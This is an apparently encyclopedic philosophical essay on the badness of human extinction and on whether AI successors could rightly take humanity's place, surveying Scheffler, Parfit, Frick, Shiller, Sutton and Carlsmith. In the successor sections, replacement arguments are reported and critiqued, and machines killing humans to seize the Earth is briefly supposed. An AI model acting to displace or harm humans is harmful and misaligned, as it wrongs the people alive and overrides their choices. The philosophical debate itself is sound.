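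How far this is true depends on how people would really react, and Hiller treats how much we value future generations as an empirical question. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in a reply published with Scheffler's lectures, suggested that people facing the end might still find meaning in caring for one another. A pianist would also plausibly go on playing, and a couple would plausibly go on enjoying their dinner. Scheffler also discusses a puzzle from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We find this funny, but if the end of humanity in fifty years would make our activities pointless, we need to explain why its end in a billion years does not.

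A partial answer is that different projects need different amounts of time. The researcher needs enough time for somebody to finish her work and for patients to benefit from it, but she doesn't need a billion years. This makes her despair in the infertile world reasonable and Alvy's unreasonable. The argument therefore gives us a reason to want humanity to last for some generations after ours, but it doesn't show that humanity should last as long as possible.

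Scheffler went further in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), which gives four reasons to care about the people who will come after us. One is self-interest, since our own lives go better if we can value what we do. Another is love of humanity, which would make its end a cause for grief. A third is that we value particular things, such as a science or a religious tradition, and valuing them partly means wanting them to last. The last is a kind of reciprocity, since future people depend on us for their existence and circumstances, and we depend on them for much of the meaning of our lives.

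The quiet ending helps to separate these reasons. Suppose the last generation took a harmless drug that kept them cheerful and absorbed in their work, and they never again wondered who would come after them. Self-interest would then give them much less reason to want humanity to survive. But if we love humanity or some human tradition, we would still have reason to be sad that it ended, just as someone who loves her garden has reason to be sad that it will die after her, even if she won't know.

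These reasons apply to people who already care about such things. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler also believes there are "attachment-independent" reasons, which come from the value of humanity itself and would apply to someone without these attachments. If so, his later position is close to Frick's, and he too has to explain what makes humanity valuable.

### Achievements still to come

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. (Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, reports on a study of how people in fact judge extinction.)

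Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. The first is classical utilitarians, such as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the destruction of humanity would be the greatest conceivable crime. They think it would be bad mostly because of the happiness that would never exist, which is the argument from additional lives again. The second group cares about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so its best achievements in these areas may lie far ahead, and the survivors of the first war could eventually resume working towards them.

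This second explanation does not need the premise that more happy people are better, since even a small future population could cure every disease and end war. It also makes the reason for survival depend on how far humanity has already progressed. In 1978 Jonathan Bennett, who rejected the idea that we must create happy people, wrote that he still wanted humanity's great adventure to continue and thought we might have important business to finish. He ultimately treated this as a personal preference that he could not derive from a principle.

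It is hard to say when humanity's unfinished business would be finished. If physicists discovered all the laws of nature and every society became just, this reason for wanting humanity to survive might disappear, even though life would be better than ever. Perhaps the arts can never be completed, because there is always another good song to write. But in that case we value people continuing to write songs rather than the completion of anything.

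Some philosophers have proposed that extinction is bad because it ends rational activity. Owen Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* considers this view as an alternative to utilitarianism. Clifton objects to utilitarianism partly because a dystopia with vastly more people could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the utopia seems far worse. But he thinks the appeal to rational activity faces even stronger versions of the same objections. He says we have reason to make existing people rational, but no reason to create more people who would be rational.

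Parfit never assumed that the future would be good. Mogensen notes that in his last discussion of the subject published in his lifetime, in 2011, Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad, and said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. An argument from what humanity could achieve shows that extinction would remove a great opportunity, but we need a further argument to show that humanity would use it well.

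### Who would extinction wrong?

An outcome can be bad even if nobody does anything wrong in bringing it about. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) used Scanlon's contractualism to examine when causing human extinction would be wrong. On this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and their reasons must concern what it would mean for them or others as individuals. For example, people who drink from a river could reasonably reject a principle that lets a factory poison it.

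Finneron-Burns examined four reasons for thinking human extinction wrong:

- It would prevent vast numbers of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause existing people psychological harm, such as grief or despair.

She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who never exist have no point of view from which to object to a principle, and neither does civilisation, although some people would suffer from knowing that it was about to end. So releasing a virus that killed everyone would be very wrong, but only because of what it did to its victims. In the quiet ending, where everyone agrees and nobody suffers, nobody would be wronged.

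The account explains well why mass killing is wrong. It fits Parfit's comparison much less well, because the war that kills everyone has only slightly more victims than the war that kills 99 per cent. Finneron-Burns could reply that Parfit was comparing how bad the outcomes are, while contractualism covers only what we owe to one another. Someone can accept her account and still agree with Frick that humanity's end would be a loss of another kind.

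Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her treatment of people who would never be born. They argue that neither her theory nor Frick's requires us to say that merely possible people have no claim to exist. Parfit had argued that we can benefit someone by creating them, even if they wouldn't have been worse off otherwise, and a person who loves their life may well be grateful that their parents had them. But being grateful to exist is not the same as having had a claim to exist. If the parents had stayed childless, there would have been no one to complain, so it seems that a person has this claim only if the parents have already met it.

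In a second paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears, who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument has some appeal. If a man's grandparents went hungry to plant an orchard for the family, he would treat them badly by cutting it down on a whim.

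It is harder to believe that this obligation never ends. The people who died fighting Nazi Germany have already benefited several generations, and their sacrifice would have been worthwhile even if humanity died out peacefully next century. Earlier generations also sacrificed a great deal for empires and royal dynasties, but we don't owe it to them to restore these. Fanciullo finds Finneron-Burns's 2022 critique of the argument convincing. We may still have a reason not to throw away what earlier generations worked for, but it probably weakens as more people benefit from their work.

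The table shows how each of these reasons applies to the quiet ending, assuming future lives would have been good, and whether the reason depends on humanity in particular.

| Reason | What it implies about the quiet ending | Does it depend on humanity as such? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional happy lives | A vast loss | No, any equally happy lives would do |
| Humanity's final value | A loss, however many people there would have been | Yes |
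| Cohen's conservation of existing value | A loss, because something valuable that exists would disappear | Yes |
| Scheffler's attachments | A loss to those who care about humanity or its traditions | Love of humanity does, but some projects need only someone to continue them |
| Future achievements | A loss, if we would have achieved them | Science does not, but some art and culture may |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Nobody is wronged | No, it protects whoever exists |
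| Sacrifices by past people | Past people are wronged | Only if they made their sacrifices for humans in particular |

The distinction in the last column becomes important if other beings could continue what humans began.

### The case for indifference

The philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes John Leslie, who wrote that "scores" of professional philosophers see no moral call to keep the human race in existence. Some doubt that future lives would be good, while others doubt that a species matters apart from its members.

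Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. Humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only because the universe will not support life for ever, so by delaying extinction we change only when the last generation lives. If we looked at the whole of time from outside, we might see no reason to prefer that the human part be longer.

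People usually compare the timing of human extinction with the timing of an individual's death. We all die eventually, but it matters a great deal to a woman of thirty whether she dies now or at ninety. The comparison has limited use because the extra sixty years would be good *for her*, and humanity is not a further person for whom extra centuries could be good. We therefore have to explain what would make a longer history better. We could point to the additional happy lives, but Lenman's conclusion then depends on the intuition of neutrality. We could also point to further achievements, and then the timing would matter until we had achieved them.

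Lenman thinks that people's wish for successors is a personal concern, like the ordinary desire to have children and leave behind something one values, so he does not conclude that we should be indifferent. Each generation can have its own wish for successors, although this may be outweighed if the children would suffer greatly. His view is quite close to Scheffler's account of reasons of attachment. But he denies that someone with no attachment to humanity, such as an alien historian, would have reason to wish that we had lasted longer.

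Mogensen discusses a related puzzle about what humanity loses by going extinct. Suppose a disease wipes out humanity in 2100. If it hadn't done so then, the same disease might have done so a few weeks later, so humanity would seem to lose almost nothing by going extinct in 2100. Philosophers have met the same problem in the case of a young woman who steps in front of a bus. If she hadn't died that day, she might have died of her injuries soon afterwards, but it would be absurd to say that the accident took only a few weeks from her. We should compare her death with the life she could have had if the bus had never hit her. For humanity, the corresponding comparison is with a future in which the disease never appeared, but nobody knows how long that future would be.

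A more basic doubt is whether a species has any value beyond that of its members. A species cannot feel pain or want anything. When Martha, the last passenger pigeon, died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, being the last of her species did not make her death any worse for her. We may regret the loss to naturalists, to the forests and to the pigeons' admirers, but a sceptic will say there is nothing else to regret. She will say the same about human extinction, except that no admirers would be left to feel the loss.

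Many conservationists agree with the biologist Michael Soulé that the untimely extinction of species is bad. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, reviews the possible grounds for this claim. An example from Richard Routley in 1973 suggests why people resist scepticism about it. The last man on Earth, knowing that he is about to die, sets out to destroy every other living thing. Most people feel that he does something wrong, though no human will ever miss what he destroys. This doesn't prove that *species* matter, because he also harms individual animals and perhaps plants. But if it would still seem bad for him to burn the paintings in the Louvre instead, some things matter apart from anyone's welfare, and humanity could be one of them. This won't persuade someone who feels nothing about the paintings, and it is hard to see what would.

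Pessimists dispute a different assumption, that humanity's future would be good. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life, human or otherwise, because of the suffering it contains. Mogensen also cites Todd May, who thinks humans torment so many animals that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. Paul Taylor, who believed that all living things have moral status, suggested in 1981 that the rest of life on Earth would probably greet our disappearance with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'"

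A person can share May's worry and still accept that humanity has final value. She might think humanity's extinction would be a real loss but still worth accepting if it spared enough animals. If humans stopped tormenting animals, she could want humanity to continue. Benatar could not agree, since he thinks even a fairly good human life is not worth starting.

### How much could humanity's own value weigh?

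Fanciullo argues that we should be suspicious of any value that goes beyond the welfare of future lives. He contrasts the "welfare aggregation view", on which the goodness of humanity's future is just the total of the good and bad in people's lives, with "additional value views", on which humanity's existence adds further value. He places Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard in the second group.

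He compares extinction with several futures. In one, everyone who will ever live is miserable, and extinction seems clearly better. In another, every life is just barely *not* worth living, and he expects most people to prefer extinction again. In a third, every life is just barely worth living, and survival is better. We can move from the second future to the third by improving one life at a time, so somewhere along the way survival must stop being worse than extinction.

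Fanciullo thinks that any choice of how much value to assign to humanity's existence would be arbitrary. Suppose there will be a hundred future people, and each life counts as either +1 or −1. With fifty good lives and fifty bad ones, total welfare is zero, so on the welfare aggregation view survival is exactly as good as extinction. If humanity's existence adds a value of 10, survival is better than extinction with 46 good lives and 54 bad ones, equally good with 45 and 55, and worse with 44 and 56. If it adds 20, survival and extinction are equally good with 40 good lives and 60 bad ones.

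Defenders might avoid choosing a figure by saying that humanity has no additional value once total welfare falls below zero. Fanciullo argues that their view would then hardly differ from the welfare aggregation view, because the additional value would decide between survival and extinction only when total welfare is exactly zero. Or defenders might say that some of these futures are neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The genius of Einstein and Bach may compare in this way, since neither was clearly the greater genius, and one more good paper from Einstein wouldn't have made him so. Fanciullo replies that there must still be a first future that is definitely worse than extinction, and that we have no principled way to find it.

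He admits that this does not show additional value views are false. There may be a correct figure that we don't know. The charge of arbitrariness would also apply to almost anyone who values more than one kind of thing. A council choosing between saving a medieval bridge and shortening ten thousand journeys to work cannot say exactly how many minutes the bridge is worth, but we don't conclude that the bridge is worthless. The welfare aggregation view has a similar problem within each life, because someone has to decide how many years of mild contentment make up for a month of agony.

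The claim that a conditional value would be tiny also seems mistaken. A marriage may be valuable for its own sake as long as neither partner abuses the other. We can't infer how much the marriage was worth when it was happy from the point at which a partner should leave. In the same way, humanity's survival could have great value whenever people's lives are good on the whole, and none otherwise. This value would rarely change the choice between survival and extinction, but it could affect how much present people should give up to make survival more likely.

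Fanciullo has since become more sympathetic to views of this kind. His paper *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) distinguishes "outright value views", on which humanity has its additional value unconditionally, from "conditional value views", on which it has that value only if some condition holds. He now thinks the recent attacks are a problem for outright views and that many conditional views can avoid them entirely, though they still face a challenge.

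If humanity's value is large but vanishes as soon as total welfare becomes negative, a single life going slightly worse could destroy an enormous amount of value. A defender of this view could say instead that the value shrinks gradually as lives get worse, much as a friendship loses its value when two friends keep treating each other badly. She would then have to say how quickly it shrinks, and any exact rate would again look arbitrary. But few of us could say exactly when a friendship stopped being worth having, and this doesn't make us doubt that it once was.

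## Whether other self-aware beings could take humanity's place

Suppose that the last humans die peacefully, childless by choice, and that self-aware machines go on proving theorems, playing Bach and arguing about justice. Some people would say that humanity had ended, and others that it had continued in a new form. Part of this disagreement is about what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns examines how philosophers use the word, through cases in which our species survives but something important seems to be lost.

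### What has to survive

The simplest answer is that humanity is all the living human beings. It would then end when the last member of *Homo sapiens* died, just as the dodo became extinct when the last dodo died. Finneron-Burns describes three cases that make this answer look too simple:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population.
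- **The Stupid Virus.** An infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. Humans still exist, but they have no complex language, art or science.
- **Hell on Earth.** Everybody leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

Members of our species are alive in all three cases. But Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would take much comfort from hearing that "a few happy people survived". The couple can't continue humanity's achievements, the virus destroys humanity's abilities, and nobody flourishes in Hell on Earth. If humanity has ended in all three cases, it must consist at least partly in its achievements, abilities and flourishing, and not just in the existence of human bodies.

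The cases aren't equally convincing. We could say that the couple are the last of humanity, just as a language with two elderly speakers left may be dying but not yet dead. Hell on Earth is even harder to describe as the end of humanity, because we would think humanity was suffering and badly needed rescue. It may be more natural to say that humanity survives there but has lost what made its survival worth wanting. Finneron-Burns notices this ambiguity when she discusses Frick, who wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or it might only be what gives humanity its value.

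The Stupid Virus is the best of the three, since a species of upright apes without language seems to have lost its humanity as well as its value. The case doesn't imply that a woman who cannot reason falls outside humanity, because she belongs to a group whose other members can reason. After the virus, no such group would exist.

But if abilities and achievements are what matter, humanity might survive without human beings. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who would include any new kinds of moral agent that we bring about. She imagines human minds uploaded to computers, or conscious machines built from scratch, that make discoveries, have emotions and live longer and more comfortable lives than ours. On Bostrom's or Ord's definition, humanity would survive in these machines even if no human beings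 were left. Someone who wants to protect humanity's future may therefore not mean that there should be people in it.

Taken literally, Bostrom's definition also covers octopuses that evolve intelligence ten million years after our extinction. It would be very odd to say that humanity survived in them, so coming from the same planet isn't enough. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. We can extend her comparison by supposing that foresters gradually replant an oak forest with beech. There would still be a forest, but someone who loved the oaks would have lost them.

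Finneron-Burns finally defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She draws on Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. It may make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

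She then concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. This is true if we are asking only whether humanity survives, because by her definition it survives in neither case. But we can't judge how good an outcome is from a definition. A world of contented machines playing Bach seems much better than an empty one, even to someone who would far rather hear humans play. Kinship could explain her preference without settling what "humanity" means. Similarly, a baker may badly want her children to take over the shop without thinking that it will cease to exist if she sells it.

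### Four futures

We can avoid the dispute about the word by asking which of the following possible futures is better. In all of them, today's humans live out their lives and nobody kills or coerces anyone. In the first three, the same number of people go on to live equally good lives for equally long.

- **Continuation:** humans keep having children, and humanity goes on.
- **Heirs:** humans die out, and equally capable, equally happy sophonts carry on human culture. They read *Middlemarch*, extend our mathematics and remember who we were.
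- **Strangers:** humans die out, and equally capable, equally happy sophonts follow, but they inherit nothing from us. Their own arts and sciences are just as good as ours, and they never learn that we existed.
- **Silence:** humans die out, and no one remains.

The table shows how five considerations rank these futures, each taken alone and assuming that the lives are good on the whole.

| Consideration | Continuation | Heirs | Strangers | Silence |
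|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Joint best | Joint best | Joint best | Worst |
| Final value of the human species | Best | Joint worst | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Final value of human capacities | Joint best | Joint best | Joint best | Worst |
| Conserving valuable things that exist | Best | Second | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Loyalty to humanity | Best | Second, if loyalty extends to what humans made | Joint worst | Joint worst |

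These views differ most clearly about Strangers. It is as good as Continuation if we care about welfare, or about reason and art wherever they occur. If we care about our species, about conserving what already exists, or about loyalty to humanity, it is no better in that respect than Silence. Heirs is less revealing. Somebody might accept it because she values reason and art in general, or because she loves *Middlemarch* in particular, and we can find out which only by asking whether she would also accept Strangers.

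Hardly anyone cares about only one of these things. A person who values the human species for its own sake can also want there to be happy lives, and she will then prefer Strangers to Silence and Continuation to both. The table also doesn't distinguish loyalty to individual humans from loyalty to humanity as a whole. Loyalty to individuals doesn't favour Continuation, because no existing human need fare worse in the other futures unless she minds what comes after her. Loyalty to humanity as a whole does favour it, but it gives only humans that preference, and the successors might be equally justified in preferring the future that contains them.

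Frick's view is hard to place in the table. The capacities he thinks make humanity special, such as language and a sense of history, all exist in Strangers too, so he can prefer Continuation only if he also values our particular history.

### The case for replacement

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, foresees a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he denies that this would be oblivion. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the passage. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) names Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as early proponents of the idea that our replacement by artificial successors could be desirable. If such machines are our children, their future is something like Heirs.

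It isn't absurd to think of a machine as our child. Adoption shows that people can be parents without passing on their genes, and a machine that learned from us might carry on more of what we value than a distant human descendant would. But the comparison with parenthood doesn't support replacing humanity, because parents usually hope that their children will outlive them without hoping that nobody else will have children.

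#### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful argument for replacing ourselves:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that we can't satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
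4. Resources are finite, and they would support much better lives if we used them for artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. So, once we can create such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He doesn't claim that we would do wrong by refusing, or that anyone should stop people from having children. He would allow each generation to be smaller than the last, without anyone dying early, and he thinks the final humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company.

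He calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle, and defends it by starting from most people's belief that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so those who suffer from the heat will owe their existence to the policy that caused it. If it is still wrong to choose that policy, the reason can't be that it makes those people worse off than they would otherwise have been. It must be that we shouldn't choose a future with lower well-being over one with higher well-being. But then it is hard to see how we could have no reason to choose the future with higher well-being.

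One objection is that lives without weakness or failure would be shallow. Shiller accepts that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but replies that we could give artificial creatures obstacles too. This is a fair answer, because a good designer would include whatever amount of difficulty improves a life. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if human bodies already provided exactly the right amount.

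Another example makes the argument harder to accept. Suppose researchers found that children born to Danes could expect much better lives than children born to Scots, for reasons that nobody could change. By the same reasoning, it would be good and decent for the Scots to have fewer and fewer children and leave Scotland to the Danes. Shiller could reply that no real difference between nations is as large as the one he imagines between humans and machines. But the proposal still seems wrong even if we imagine a larger difference. The Scots' wish to continue as a people appears to be some reason against it, even though Danish children matter just as much as Scottish children.

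The argument also requires that we lose comparatively little by being replaced. If Scheffler is right about how much our own lives gain from the prospect of future people, our loss depends on whether we would feel the same about artificial successors. A cancer researcher might not mind if a machine finished her work, though by then there might be no human patients left to benefit. A rabbi whose life's work is to pass on a tradition might mind a great deal.

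Finally, Shiller relies on Lenman's argument that an earlier end to humanity isn't bad in itself. Someone who accepts it because she thinks extra happy generations add no value to the world must say the same about extra generations of happy machines. She could still hold that if someone is going to exist anyway, it should be someone whose life goes well. But she would have no reason to create the machines if the alternative was Silence, so she couldn't share many successionists' hope of filling the universe with happy minds.

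#### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that we should make our peace with succession because we can't prevent it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation directs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
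3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AI systems or AI-augmented humans. Sutton encourages us to be proud of them. He sees their arrival as one of the great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to things it designs. He suggests that we can choose whether to celebrate such minds as our offspring or recoil from them.

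Even if all four of Sutton's premises are true, they support only a prediction about what will happen. He accepts this, and says that succession could turn out well or badly. Calling our successors "offspring" is little reassurance if we can choose whether to use the word. Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton answers that humanity's record is poor and that most people have little control over the world as it is. Those are good reasons to be open to change, but people who want change should still ask what kind they will get, as Patel says of Russia before the Bolshevik Revolution.

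#### Page, Musk and the "worthy successor"

The word "speciesist" entered this debate through a private argument in 2015. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), an essay by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing that we should let digital minds take over. If those minds would be persons with the same moral status as us, Page had a point against anyone who thought they didn't matter. But someone can grant them full moral status and still object to their taking over, just as we can consider foreigners our equals and still object to an invasion.

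Musk's position may have changed. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main system. Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, though he did not say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards.

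Samuel attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace humanity. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. In his view, the capacity for experience and moral value may be the rarest thing in the universe. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and kinds of value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it.

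The image, though attractive, assumes that only the flame matters. Someone who keeps her grandmother's oil lamp values it for more than its light, so a brighter electric bulb is no substitute. Faggella needs a reason other than the bulb's brightness to think that the lamp's owner is making a mistake.

A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he wouldn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. He was in effect claiming that such systems would be Heirs and not Strangers. But to carry on a culture, successors would have to value at least some of it, and training on our books doesn't guarantee that they would, just as a forger can study Vermeer's brushstrokes without caring about painting.

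Some people who expect posthuman successors do not welcome this sort of replacement. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes those who would let AI supplant us from those who want posthumans to be "extensions of us", for example by uploading their minds. Torres thinks both outlooks favour our extinction. The distinction still matters to the people involved, because if uploading works, a woman who uploads herself may go on living and remember her childhood, whereas she would be dead if a new machine took her place.

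*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionism appeals to people building a technology they think might destroy humanity because it relieves a painful conflict by letting them see themselves as heroes. This may well be true of some of them. That is a reason to be wary of how readily they accept the conclusion, but it isn't an objection to Shiller's premises. Critics of replacement have a motive too, since they would be among those replaced.

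### Successors who feel nothing

Critics of replacement often conflate three objections: that the successors may not be conscious, that replacing us would wrong the people now alive, and that the world would lose something valuable. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others, and the doubt about consciousness doesn't depend on humanity having any special value. If the machines feel nothing, Faggella's flame would not survive in them, and an apparent case of Heirs would actually be a case of Silence.

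Shiller defends his assumption briefly, noting that artificial networks already reproduce some of what neurons do. If they could reproduce all of it, we could build creatures that acted just as we do, and we would be under pressure to think that they had experiences, as we are with animals whose behaviour and brains resemble ours. He admits that this last inference is debatable. The inference is weaker for machines trained to talk as we do, because we would expect them to describe feelings whether or not they had any.

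The American blogger Scott Alexander adds conditions beyond consciousness in *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024). He asks whether AI successors would be separate individuals and whether they would care about things like art and philosophy. A single vast mind that felt mild satisfaction as it made more computer chips might be conscious, but few people would regard it as a worthy successor.

This uncertainty matters even to someone who cares only about total welfare. Suppose that humans would produce one unit of welfare a year for a million years, and that machines would produce two units a year if they can feel and none if they can't. Suppose also that the chance that they can feel is 90 per cent. If we replace ourselves now, the expected total is

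0.9 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 1,800,000 units.

If a century of research would settle the question, we could wait and replace ourselves only if the machines turned out to feel. The expected total is then

100 + (0.9 × 2 × 999,900) + (0.1 × 1 × 999,900) = 1,899,910 units.

The delay means losing fewer than a hundred units, but it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly a million. So those who want to maximise welfare have good reason to wait, provided that humanity is likely to survive the delay.

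If no amount of research could settle the question, the same calculation would favour immediate replacement, because 1.8 million is more than the one million humans would produce. Many people would think it reckless to stake the existence of all conscious life on nine-to-one odds. They would be rejecting the rule that we should maximise expected welfare, but they would not have to believe that humanity matters more than other minds.

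The objection doesn't apply to successors who plainly do feel. An alien species with nervous systems like ours, or an upgraded chimpanzee, would pass any reasonable test for feeling. Anyone who still objects to their taking our place must have another reason.

### Replacing people against their will

If machines killed us and took the Earth, they would wrong eight billion people, no matter how happy or cultured the machines were. We don't need to value humanity as a species to see this. It would be just as wrong for humans to do the same to a planet of peaceful aliens.

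In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024, the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that people who fear AI are treating a new kind of mind as a mere enemy. He thinks we should approach such minds with gentleness, but without assuming that they will be gentle in return. His example is Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears he lived among in Alaska and was killed by one of them.

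Carlsmith also distinguishes an agent's values from its respect for other people's boundaries. Liberal societies contain people whose aims seem pointless to their neighbours, and they usually get along as long as nobody steals or kills. If a machine wanted only to make paper clips, we might find its life empty, but the urgent problem would be its willingness to kill us to make them. A machine with admirable tastes would have no more right to kill us. This suggests that humans and artificial minds could share a future, so we needn't choose which of them should have all of it. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of his interview series, Faggella summarizes his guest's answer in similar terms and describes the successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization".

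Shiller and Sutton both try to avoid the objection. Shiller rules out force, and Sutton says that change should be voluntary. But voluntary extinction would require almost everyone to choose not to have children. If only one person in a thousand insisted on having a family, those eight million people would be more than enough to keep the species going. Humanity would then die out only if somebody stopped them, and Shiller says he isn't claiming anyone should. If we respect people's choices, the likely result is a smaller human population living beside the machines rather than being replaced by them.

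Sutton's hope that change will be voluntary is also in tension with his claim that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Suppose the machines legally buy up most of the land and energy, until few humans can afford to raise a child. Nobody has used violence, but it would be misleading to say that humanity had chosen to die out. Sutton warns us not to feel entitled to run the future because we were here first. He is right that being first gives us no claim to direct the next million years, but it may still give us a claim not to lose our homes, as it would if the newcomers were human.

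Alexander thinks some resistance to replacement would remain even if AI successors met all his conditions. His example is an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take over the solar system. Most of us would want to fight, even if the aliens loved philosophy. But like Williams's story of the aliens who decide to remove us, this case can't show that we value humanity as such, because the aliens intend to commit murder. To test whether we do, we could imagine that the fleet is due to arrive a year after the last human has died peacefully. If it still saddens us that the aliens will have the Earth and we won't, our sadness must be about something other than their victims, since there would be none.

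### What would be lost without any victims

Suppose we know that the successors are conscious and flourishing, and that every human freely chose not to have children. Then neither of the other objections applies. If replacement is still a loss, something about humanity must have value that the successors don't replace.

Samuel defends this thought in her *Vox* essay. She argues that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point, because "it's always value to someone", and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is close to Williams's claim that humans matter to humans, and it answers successionists who say that we should step aside because the machines would be worth more to the universe. But the beings in Heirs and Strangers would be valuable to themselves too. Samuel's point gives humans a reason to want humanity to continue, but it doesn't show that the world would be worse without us.

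She also concedes that we can't expect humans to look the same in a million years. Even our jaws have changed since our ancestors took up farming. So she is dissatisfied with humanists who want us to remain as we are, and she asks for a new humanism that can help us decide what to become. This raises a problem for anyone who values the species, because if our remote descendants differ from us more than the Heirs would, it is not obvious why we should welcome the descendants but mourn if the Heirs took our place. Ancestry is one difference, but it seems a weak reason to prefer the descendants once everything else has changed.

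Some people fear AI successors because even a small difference between an AI's values and ours could, given enough time and power, lead to a future we would find worthless. Carlsmith notes that other humans' values differ from ours too, and our great-grandchildren's will differ more. If small differences are that dangerous, keeping the future human isn't enough to solve the problem. And if we can trust our great-grandchildren with a future we wouldn't have designed, we might be able to trust a non-human person we had brought up well.

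Still, we can regret the loss of something even when an equally good thing takes its place. Cornish died out as an everyday language around the end of the eighteenth century. Many people feel that something of value was lost, and some have worked hard to revive the language, even though English is at least as rich and the grandchildren of the last Cornish speakers were presumably no less happy for growing up with it. If these people are right, Strangers could be a loss even though it contains as much art and happiness as Continuation. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things would explain why.

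Other benefits could outweigh a loss of this kind. Few people would have forbidden Cornish parents to teach their children English if it gave the children a much better life. In *Strangers*, the successors are only as happy as we would have been, so no gain in happiness offsets the loss. The successors Shiller describes are much happier, and a person who regrets the end of humanity could still conclude that Shiller is right on balance. She would have to decide how much extra happiness would make up for the loss, and nobody has proposed a convincing figure.

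Frick imagines another future that helps show what we would regret losing. In it, the human species continues as a series of separate generations, each of which starts from scratch and never learns that the others existed. He says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost. The Heirs, by contrast, are made of silicon but know our songs and tell their young about us. Someone who would choose these humans over the Heirs values the species, or at least the human body and its line of descent. If she would choose the Heirs, she values what humans have made and handed on, and for her other self-aware beings could take humanity's place, as long as they remembered it.

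## What people judge about species, and whether it counts as evidence

Philosophers on every side of these disputes make claims about what most people think. Kagan doubted that anybody thinks less of Superman for coming from Krypton, Williams said we already have an idea of loyalty to our species, and Parfit expected most people to misjudge how much worse a war would be if it killed everyone. Psychologists have tested versions of all three claims. Philosophers disagree about whether a view's popularity is any evidence for it.

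### Measuring speciesism

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, asked whether speciesism is a stable attitude that psychologists can measure. Over five studies with students and online samples, they developed a questionnaire, the *Speciesism Scale*, and tested what it predicts. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree with statements such as that it is morally acceptable to trade animals like possessions, or to keep them in circuses for human entertainment.

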